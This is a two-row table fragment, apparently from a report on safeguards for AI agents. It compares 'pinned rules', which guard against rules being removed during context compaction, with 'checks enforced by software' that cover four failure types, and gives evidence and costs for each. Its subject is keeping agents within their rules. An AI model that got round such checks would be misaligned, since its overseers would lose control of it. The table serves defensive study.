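| Pinned rules | Removal | Controlled tests of seven models | About 47 tokens per compaction; outdated rules may remain |
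| Checks enforced by software | All four | Agent experiments; one security audit by Huang and colleagues | Setup and approvals; covers only what software can check |
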